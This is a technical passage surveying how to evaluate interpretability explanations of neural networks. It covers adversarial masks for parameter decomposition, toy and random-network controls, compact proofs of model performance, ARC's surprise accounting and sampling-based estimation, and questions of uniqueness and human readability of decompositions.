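This is why Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimizer share one mask across a batch. Noise that is positive on one token has an even chance of being negative on the next, so a shared mask gains little from it. If the noise in the example is independent across the batch's 65,536 tokens, the best shared mask can raise the average score by only about 0.016, compared with 5 for a mask tuned to a single token. If the decomposition wrongly ignores a subcomponent's real effect, that effect is likely to recur across many tokens, so a shared mask can exploit it.

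The restriction also makes the test more relevant in practice. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter only in biological texts. This mask is unlikely to match the random noise on a particular recipe or news story. If it still changed the model's predictions on many unrelated texts, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw.

VPD's large errors under a shared mask are therefore hard to dismiss as harmless noise. Some of the error could still be noise, because the optimizer can adjust about 39,000 numbers to fit a single batch. To check, the finished mask could be applied to a second batch, where the errors would persist if they came from a systematic flaw but be much smaller if the mask had fitted noise.

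VPD may also fail partly because the test treats each rank-one piece separately. If a mechanism consists of two such pieces, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, which may do more damage than removing the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much this matters, or how much robustness is enough in general. They suggest requiring a decomposition to withstand the removals that people are likely to make in practice. That suits someone planning a particular edit, but it doesn't set a common threshold for comparing decompositions.

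### Networks with known mechanisms

None of these tests can confirm that a decomposition has found the right parts of an ordinary network. Researchers can check this only in networks whose mechanisms they already know, which are usually very small. The developers of APD and SPD began with a network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W stores one feature, and the network needs a column only when its feature is present. The right decomposition of W therefore has one rank-one piece per column. One version of the network stores 5 features in 2 numbers, and another stores 40 in 10.

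In their work on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the two steps. This directly tests for feature splitting, because a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents to describe such a map, but a 2 × 2 identity matrix should give only two pieces. The table compares the recovered columns of W with the true ones. A direction score of 1 means the directions match perfectly, and a size below 1 means the recovered pieces are too small.

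| Network | Expected pieces | APD: direction, size | SPD: direction, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | 5 | 0.998, 0.89 | 1.000, 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | 40 | 0.996, 0.94 | 1.000, 1.01 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | 5 + 2 | Did not recover them | 1.000, 0.99 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | 40 + 10 | Did not recover them | 1.000, 1.03 |

In the smaller network with an identity matrix, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for W and two for the identity matrix, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. APD found the right directions in the first two networks, but its pieces were about a tenth too small, and Braun and colleagues had to adjust the method to work on the smaller of the two.

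A second network computes 100 functions of the form y = x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. APD found one component for each function. Braun and colleagues could remove random combinations of inactive components with little effect on the output, but the output changed a great deal when they also removed the component for the current input. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them sometimes caused large errors in that function.

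APD divided this network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function, while SPD found 50 pieces that are nearly always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 pieces as a single mechanism of rank 50. They think SPD's result is correct and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k, the number of components it keeps active. When they made SPD's penalty on causal importance too strong, SPD also split the matrix into about 100 parts, but its error under random masks rose.

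Counting active units would favor APD's decomposition, the rejected answer. On an input with one feature, it needs about one active component, while SPD's needs one subcomponent for the input matrix and 50 for the output matrix. A code based on probabilities removes most of this advantage, because units that are always active take no bits to name. Both decompositions then need about 6.6 bits each to identify one function out of 100.

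The disagreement also shows that we can know what a network computes without knowing how. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which decomposition of the output matrix was correct, so their result there doesn't test the method against a known answer. The identity matrix is a stronger test because they inserted it themselves. SPD also recovered the expected input pieces when the neurons were spread over two or three layers. However, success in such small networks is only modest evidence about language models, for which random masks alone proved too weak.

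### Random networks

A network with random weights is the opposite control because it has learned nothing. If a method scores equally well on a trained network and a random one, the score is not evidence that the method has found learned mechanisms. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this weakness in automated scores of how interpretable a transformer's units are. Most language models are transformers.

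The structure of text may explain much of this. Even a network with random weights gives different tokens different activation vectors. A latent can therefore respond consistently to one word, and a person or language model can easily describe it, although the network has learned nothing about that word. The latent does describe the activations, but the pattern comes from the text.

Description length could have the same problem, so a comparison of frontiers should include a random network with the same architecture, decomposed with the same settings. The advantage of the trained network's curve over the random network's would show how much of the score depends on training. Output error can be misleading in this test because a random network usually predicts all tokens with nearly equal probability, so an explanation with no active units already reproduces its output well. Dividing the error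 by the error of the empty explanation would partly correct for this, but the ratio becomes unreliable when both errors are close to zero. Measuring activation error in both networks is a useful second check.

Researchers can also make the explanation random and leave the network as it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines of this kind. To test a frontier, one could give the decoder random directions, train only the encoder, and plot the result beside an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents. A small gap would mean that most of the score comes from a large dictionary and a good encoder, and little from the directions the SAE learned.

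### Failures, symptoms and tests

| Failure | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The dictionary grows in step with the training text | Use fresh text without repeated passages, and count the dictionary |
| Feature splitting | More capacity produces more live units | Train at several sizes, and count live units and multiple matches |
| Incomplete circuit | The circuit is more confident than the network | Measure KL divergence, and use adversarial masks |
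| Inactive pieces that cancel one another | Joint removal works but partial removal does not | Use random masks, then adversarial masks shared across a batch |
| Transcoders that correct earlier errors | Accuracy collapses under another replacement protocol | Test under all three protocols |
| Wrong parts with the right output | Often none in an ordinary network | Decompose a network with known mechanisms |
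| Patterns that come from the text | A random network scores about as well | Repeat the decomposition on random weights |

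## Scores that name no units: proof length and surprise

A frontier over active units depends on how someone defines a unit and how many bits it takes to name one. Two other scores avoid these choices by measuring how much an explanation helps someone learn about the network, whether it uses neurons, latents, pieces of weight or anything else. The first measures how much the explanation shortens a proof that the network performs well, and the second measures how much less surprising it makes the network's behavior.

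### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They then prove that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. The full proof consists of that argument and a much longer record of the program's run, so they measure proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run. They also score each proof on tightness, which is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

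The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. The brute-force proof runs a network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible lists. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

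The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, and roughly 230,000 times as much as a number 10 smaller. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the list and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

A much shorter proof uses only part of this. It checks lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 5, 40, 12, 9, it checks lists made from 40 and 9 alone, from 40, 9 and 5, and from 40, 9 and 12. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original list right, roughly because attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The computation needed grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

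Sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three. They apply the same worst-case assumption to all sufficiently small numbers. Some also replace the matrix of attention scores with its largest rank-one component, which is about 620 times larger than the next.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
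| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.07 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, terms minimized separately | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | 2 million | 63.3% | 8,192 |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,192 |

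The last column counts the numbers in each proof that must be calculated directly because the explanation does not account for them. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The operation counts and dimensions are rounded to powers of two.

The table shows how much a bound can weaken when a proof takes the worst case of each term separately. Suppose the network is right whenever f + g is positive. For small values of some input, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. For large values, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9. A proof that minimizes f and g separately combines the f of a small value with the g of a large one, gets 0 − 1 = −1, and has to count the answer as wrong. If the proof first adds g's average for each value to f, it gets 10 in both cases. The remaining variation in g can subtract at most 1, so the bound is 9. Gross and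 colleagues use this method to raise the average proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, though they generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same type, however, better understanding goes with tighter bounds. The bound is tighter for networks that fit the explanation better because their attention scores are closer to rank one. For one type of proof, closeness to rank one accounts for 41 percent of the variation in tightness.

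Gross and colleagues also applied the approach to longer lists, covering 604 networks and lists of up to 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy on average.

Small errors are the main obstacle to short proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole product with a rank-one matrix causes little error. Replacing each matrix separately would shorten the proof, but the proof must then assume that the errors combine in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when such errors don't build up, there is often no short explanation of why.

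The proofs in the last two rows of the table simplify the same path in the same way, yet one guarantees 63.3 percent accuracy and the other practically none. A proof's score therefore depends on the skill of whoever wrote it, as well as on the explanation. This makes a loose bound only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

### Proofs from rival explanations

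The closest precedent for ranking rival explanations this way is *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, one through matrices that represent the permutations and the other through special subsets of the permutations. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which neurons correspond to pairs of vectors from a small set that the permutations rearrange.

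In their proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealized network from the explanation, calculate how far the right answer leads in it, and bound the difference between it and the real network. An input counts as correct if the lead is too large for that difference to overturn. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

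Comparing proofs ranks explanations with different vocabularies by a common standard, which a comparison of decompositions needs. But the team that proposed the winning explanation also wrote the proofs for its rivals, and a more inventive prover might have found better ones. The result would be more reliable if the supporters of each explanation wrote their own proofs.

A proof can reveal that an explanation only restates the data, as in work on networks that do modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face). Earlier researchers had described the MLP layer of such a network by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this description compresses nothing, because it is just the layer's table of outputs. The paper instead treats the neurons as terms in a numerical approximation to an integral. Wu and colleagues say this makes it possible to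 bound the network's error in linear time.

Those proofs all required people to analyze each network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe that starts from a learned dictionary. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error before layer l) + transition error,

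where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two vectors. The transition error is the gap between what the layer does to the reconstructed vector and the crosscoder's own reconstruction at the next layer. If K is 2 and each transition adds 0.01, the bound reaches 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23 after ten layers, although the transitions add only 0.1 in total.

Part of the transition error comes from latents that act on the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the latent with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the others as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, that latent accounted for an average of 30 percent of the total input a neuron received from latents. Penalizing the rest during training raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

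In the second layer, keeping only the largest latent at each neuron preserved 10 percent of performance in an ordinary crosscoder and 63 percent in a penalized one. The proof still gives a useful bound only within a single MLP layer, not for the whole model. However, interactions between latents do add to the proof's length, whereas counts of active units leave them out.

### Surprise accounting

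The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers proofs too strict for large networks. A proof must rule out every harmful interaction, including those nobody has reason to expect. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes estimates that treat parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't have to be based on the worst case. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

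ARC measures the quality of these explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or the facts about the network that happened to hold. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation assigns to the behavior. Their sum resembles the length of a two-part code.

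The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the behavior has 256 bits of surprise. ARC then adds facts about the circuit one at a time:

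1. The final gate is an OR. This fact takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits.
2. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern. This takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding connections. The halves now tend to disagree, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125.
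3. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. This takes 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

| Facts included | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
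| All three | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An ordinary two-part code would need only a few bits to describe the 256 outputs as "always TRUE", but that would not explain why *this* circuit produces them. In surprise accounting, we start from the circuit and look for facts about its gates that make the outputs expected.

It also adds length and error, so the result can depend on the number of cases. In the middle rows of the table, adding the NOT pattern takes 15 bits and saves about 0.059 bits per case, so it lowers the total only if there are at least 255 cases. The circuit has 256, which isn't an arbitrary number because it covers every possible input, but a language model has no such natural number of cases.

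The number of bits in the explanation also depends on what someone would have expected beforehand, so choosing those expectations amounts to choosing a code. The final gate takes 1 bit because ARC assumes that AND and OR are equally likely. It would take 2 bits if four kinds of gate were equally likely.

ARC later applied the method to trained networks in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks. One has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Its output is a different linear function of the inputs in each of several regions. The explanation checks the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions (4 bits), and whether the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in each of two other regions (about 22 bits). This adds up to around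 40 bits and leaves almost no surprise in the behavior.

ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing the weights. That number cannot exceed the number of bits needed to state the weights. For 10 parameters at 32 bits each, the limit is 320 bits, but ARC thinks the actual amount of optimization could plausibly be about 40 bits.

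ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger network, it found that five of the 16 neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases excluding a recent one. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same kind of analysis. Checking every linear region would not help, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights. The language model that VPD decomposed has about 155,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

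### Estimating from weights instead of sampling

Much of ARC's work since 2025 has used the more practical test of whether an explanation helps to estimate a network's average output with less computation than running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much computation this could save with an event that occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately from about 3 million samples and multiply them.

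ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's weights, that allows an estimate of the network's average output at least as accurate as sampling gives in the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The method must be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that unseen inputs behave like those already tested. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method whose estimate was otherwise 0 would change it only for those hundred inputs.

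An explanation could satisfy a first version of this principle by just stating the average. ARC therefore requires good estimates for questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list every answer. The explanation is allowed to be as hard for people to understand as the weights.

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as means and correlations, for each layer in turn, without running the network. For a network with n neurons per layer, the method is in theory n times as fast as sampling, provided that n is large and the required accuracy is high enough.

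In tests on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30 percent. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimized the code.

The method works because random weights have no special structure to describe. Training adds structure, so the method would need an explanation that specifies which statistics to follow. ARC's best guess is that this explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the weights, which would bring the work close to parameter decomposition. But in a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its members says that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type. ARC has also launched a public contest,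 with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks.

### Compared with counting active units

| Score | What counts as length | What counts as accuracy | What happens to a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier over active units | Names of the active units, and sometimes the dictionary | Agreement with the network on sampled text | It can win if the test reuses the training text and leaves out the dictionary |
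| Compact proof | Operations needed to run the proof | Guaranteed performance on a defined set of inputs | It becomes the brute-force proof, which is exact but very long |
| Surprise accounting | Bits for the explanation's free choices | Bits of surprise left in the behavior | It needs about one bit per yes-or-no case, so it wins only if there are few cases or no pattern |
| Matching sampling | Computing time, with a limit on the explanation's size | Squared error of the estimate | It cannot hold the answers to all the random questions |

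Proof length and description length can differ greatly. A brute-force program takes only a few lines to write, but running it on the networks that find the largest of four numbers takes 141 trillion operations. Adding a list of the correct outputs wouldn't shorten the proof, because the program would still have to confirm that the network produces them. Wu and colleagues require that a false explanation never raise the bound above the true accuracy, though it may weaken the bound.

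Under surprise accounting, the table sometimes has the lower total. For a circuit like ARC's with n inputs, the best explanation takes 3n − 1 bits and the table takes 2ⁿ. With two inputs, the table is shorter, at 4 bits compared with 5. With three they tie at 8, and with sixteen the explanation takes 47 bits and the table 65,536. ARC accepts that the table is a good enough explanation if a network has only memorized some facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

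Output KL divergence gives an explanation credit for accounting for the network's errors. The proofs described here do not, because they concern only how often the network is right. Gross and colleagues' method allows other measures of performance, so a fair comparison between decompositions could use a bound on the KL divergence instead.

### What a contest between latents and subcomponents would need

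An SAE explanation and a parameter decomposition could serve as competing proofs only if both were used to prove the same statement about the same network over the same defined set of inputs. The set must be so large that testing every input would take a lot of compute. For a fixed text, running the network is already a complete proof of its loss, so an explanation could only reduce the compute the proof needs.

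In VPD's decomposition, the 205 subcomponents active on an average token contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. A proof that used only those subcomponents would need 36 to 90 times fewer multiplications than one that used the original matrices, assuming that finding them and bounding the effect of all the others took no work.

Bounding that effect is the hard part. The simplest proof would allow the inactive subcomponents to have any masks, but it could guarantee nothing useful, because Bushnaq and colleagues found masks that make the network far worse than uniform guessing. A better proof would have to use the subcomponents' actual weights to show that their effects stay small. It would also need a rule for which subcomponents are active on whole classes of inputs, because VPD's selector works on one passage at a time.

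A proof for SAEs could follow the crosscoder proof. An SAE trained on a single layer isn't enough, because the proof needs latents at every layer and a bound on the error in each step between them. It would also need to handle attention, for which the crosscoder work offers only an initial decomposition.

Comparing the total surprise of rival explanations would require a shared assumption about what the network might have been like before anyone explained it, and a rule for counting each explanation's free parameters. ARC has suggested training something like an SAE to minimize total surprise directly. The million SAE latents for Llama 3.1 8B contain more numbers than the network itself, so they could not qualify as a full understanding if every number counted at full precision.

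No published work appears to compare latents and subcomponents by proof length or surprise. The permutation networks would be a good place to start. They have a hidden layer that both a transcoder and a parameter decomposition can describe, their 14,400 inputs are few enough to check the true accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' proof provides a baseline for both methods.

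## Ties between explanations, and whether the shorter one is easier to understand

An explanation that scores best under several codes and passes every test for cheating may still tie with a rival that uses quite different units. It may also be harder to understand than a longer explanation.

### Two patterns in the same data

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in data is real if someone could use it to describe the data in fewer bits than an exact copy takes. His example is a set of pictures, each with 10 rows of 90 dots. A program drew alternating black and white blocks, ten dots wide, and added noise at levels from 1 to 50 percent. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks takes only a few bits, but the description also has to include a list of the dots that noise reversed. The entropy formula gives the approximate length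 of that list.

| Dots reversed | Bits to list them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 percent the blocks save nothing, so by Dennett's test the picture no longer contains the pattern, although the same program drew it.

Dennett then imagines two observers who see different patterns in the same data and dismiss different dots as noise. Suppose, with invented figures, that Jones's rule takes 30 bits and gets 10 percent of the 900 dots wrong, while Brown's takes 200 bits and gets 5 percent wrong. Including the bits needed to correct the errors, Jones's description takes about 452 bits and Brown's about 458. Dennett argues that the choice between a compact pattern with more noise and a longer one with less is up to the observer, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. He was mainly interested in beliefs, and argued that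 two accounts of what a person believes could differ, and even predict different behavior, without any deeper fact making one of them correct.

More data would settle the matter only for someone who wants to recover every dot. On a picture ten times as large, that person would need about 2,800 bits with Brown's explanation and about 4,250 with Jones's. Someone who can accept one wrong dot in ten has no reason to learn Brown's longer rule. A user makes the same choice when setting an error limit on a frontier.

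A network differs from a picture because researchers can change it and see what happens. If two explanations have equal length and error but disagree about the effect of removing a piece of the network, an experiment can decide between them. Dennett's conclusion is therefore most plausible for explanations that also agree about the result of every such experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to the opposite view. They argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behavior, made up of its internal computations, but they accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and goals.

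### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one right decomposition and a method reliably finds it, training the decomposition with different random seeds should produce the same units. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by matching each unit in one run with the most similar unit in another and averaging the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
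| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD input vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD output vectors | 0.48 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on the network's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the network's output | 0.35 |
| VPD groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD input or output vectors before training | 0.13 |
| VPD whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

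This order is almost the reverse of the order on the frontier. The layer-trained transcoders agree best across seeds, but VPD dominated them on the frontier. Transcoders trained on the network's output agree slightly less than VPD does, but beat it in some of the matched tests. A likely reason is that a layer-trained transcoder has to match all 768 coordinates of a layer's output, while an output-trained one has more freedom because it only has to preserve the predictions.

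Agreement also doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces, normally gives the same pieces every time, whether or not the network uses them separately.

The averages don't show how the matches are distributed. An average of 0.48 could mean that 40 percent of VPD's output vectors recur exactly and the rest match no better than before training, or that nearly all of them recur approximately. The similarity of two whole subcomponents, which are rank-one, is the similarity of their input vectors multiplied by that of their output vectors, so an exact repeat scores 1. The average for whole subcomponents is 0.28, so at most about 28 percent of them can be exact repeats.

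Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition to converge on. They suggest that networks learn easily partly because many different solutions work well, and that many different decompositions could likewise be faithful to the network's mechanisms. They think the same may be true of dictionary methods. They regard agreement across seeds as desirable but less important than faithfulness.

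Two runs could find different descriptions of the same matrix that have equal length and no error. For the matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, any two perpendicular directions give a pair of rank-one pieces that add up to the matrix exactly. If one run's directions are turned 45 degrees from another's, the best match is 0.71 between vectors and 0.5 between whole pieces. With 768 dimensions, randomly turned sets of directions would match at only about 0.12, roughly the level of VPD's vectors before training.

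Grouping the pieces would remove this kind of disagreement, because each pair adds up to the same matrix. But VPD's groups match at only 0.32, compared with 0.28 for single subcomponents. Either this freedom explains little of the disagreement, or the grouping method, which Bushnaq and colleagues barely tuned, did not find the right groups. The runs may also disagree because training stops at different imperfect solutions. The main decomposition fails against a strong adversary, so it is too early to conclude that all the runs are faithful.

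### Several explanations that fit

Changing a dictionary's size also changes the units it gives. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs converge on one complete list of basic features. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others could replace similar latents already there.

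Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It often split a latent into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, while the latents of large ones are often not basic. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task or looking for another method. One could also choose the size by description length, but the result would depend on the error limit and the code, so it would not show that the chosen latents are the basic ones.

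In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and that a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it inside the network did not identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm could fit it in several places. Stricter tests might exclude some of these explanations. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts a network's behavior and helps people control it may be good enough.

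Some apparent ties between explanations are later broken. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with the two earlier explanations of the permutation networks, which both seemed valid although they contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues later gave proofs that favored a third explanation over both. Before accepting that there is no fact of the matter, it is worth trying a test that the rival explanations were not designed to pass.

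### The cost of interpreting the parts

Even an explanation without rivals can be hard to read. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the cost of an explanation in two. The representation cost is their earlier count of bits for the parts and the wiring between them. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to state how to translate those parts into terms that a person understands. They prove that

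L(explanation) ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost.

The proof treats the right-hand side as one possible way to send the explanation. A receiver can reconstruct what the network computes from the parts and the wiring, then use the translation rule to turn that into the explanation. The shortest possible message can't be longer than this one, apart from a small fixed overhead. However, the sum is only an upper limit, so it could fall from 2,000 bits to 1,500 while the explanation itself grows from 900 bits to 1,200.

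Now suppose someone splits the same network into different parts and lowers the representation cost. The parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues is that the new version has the smaller total only if

bits saved on representation ≥ extra bits needed for interpretation.

A decomposition with fewer parts can take more bits to label. In an invented example, the original has 40 parts, each of which needs a 20-bit label, for a total of 800 bits. The new one has only 25 parts, but each responds to a mixture of unrelated things and needs an 80-bit label, for a total of 2,000 bits.

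| Decomposition | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 parts with simple labels | 4,000 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 25 parts with complicated labels | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The new decomposition saves 1,000 bits on representation but adds 1,200 for interpretation, so it loses by 200 bits. It would win if its labels took fewer than 72 bits each. Gauderis and colleagues warn that this kind of loss could occur if a method used nonlinear parts in place of parts that correspond to human concepts in a simple, linear way. It probably also occurs in the SAEs of Mencattini and colleagues, whose most efficient latents mixed several concepts. In an article reposted by Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse similarly argues that the more complex an interpretation one of Dennett's patterns requires, the less real that pattern is likely to be.

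Nobody knows how to measure in bits how hard a decomposition is to interpret, and the difficulty differs from person to person. This is why Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that favors structures people expect to find interpretable. If the shorter of two decompositions in this code is never harder to interpret, it always satisfies the criterion too. But constructing such a code requires already knowing which structures people find easier to interpret, which is what the code was meant to help determine.

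The criterion is especially hard to apply to latents and subcomponents because it assumes the same translation method for both decompositions. A label for an SAE latent usually describes what the latent detects, but a subcomponent's label should also cover what the subcomponent writes and when that affects the output. A fair test would use labels that cover the same information for both.

Representation cost also involves a trade-off, because splitting a network into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds connections between parts. Gauderis and colleagues expect these connections to remain manageable, because any function a computer can calculate efficiently has a decomposition into a polynomial number of parts, each with a few inputs. But a polynomial number can still be very large. If the number of connections grew with the square of the number of units, 10,000 units would have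 100 million connections, far too many for anyone to read.

### The assumption that people can understand the result

Compression helps with understanding only if people can learn to recognize the patterns that make a network compressible. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on this in their grouping method, where they assume that longer descriptions of a computation tend to be harder to understand, and that reusing the same components on different inputs makes it easier to combine separate explanations into a general one. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither follows from the mathematics of codes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

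They call the broader assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of a system such as a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak form covers only most of the important behavior. They call the principle a conjecture and don't argue for it. They also don't define "explanatory complexity class", a key term that determines which systems the principle covers.

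The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but no explanation could make understandable to people. Even the shorter of two decompositions would then have units with no useful labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that good evidence against even the weak form of the principle should lead researchers to reconsider mechanistic interpretability.

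Gauderis and colleagues add that their theorems don't depend on the principle. If it fails for a network, they expect a search using a code designed around human concepts to find no shorter decomposition, so the failure would be visible. This is only partly reassuring, because a search can also find none when the training method is poor.

### Tests of readability and usefulness

Intruder detection is one way to test readability. A language model is given four texts on which a unit is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The task is easier when the unit responds to one recognizable kind of text.

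Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's scores improved sharply when they ignored causal importances of 0.1 or less. With this cutoff, subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of layer-trained transcoders and better than those of output-trained transcoders. Training these transcoders on the network's output improved their match with its predictions and their position on the frontier, but made their latents less coherent.

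The cutoff makes the comparison with VPD less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it by showing that low importances contribute little to accuracy, but they varied the cutoff only for VPD. Ignoring weak activations might have improved the transcoders' scores too. The test also measures only when a unit is active, not how it affects the rest of the network. And since random networks do about as well as trained ones on automated interpretability scores, a coherent unit may reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the network learned.

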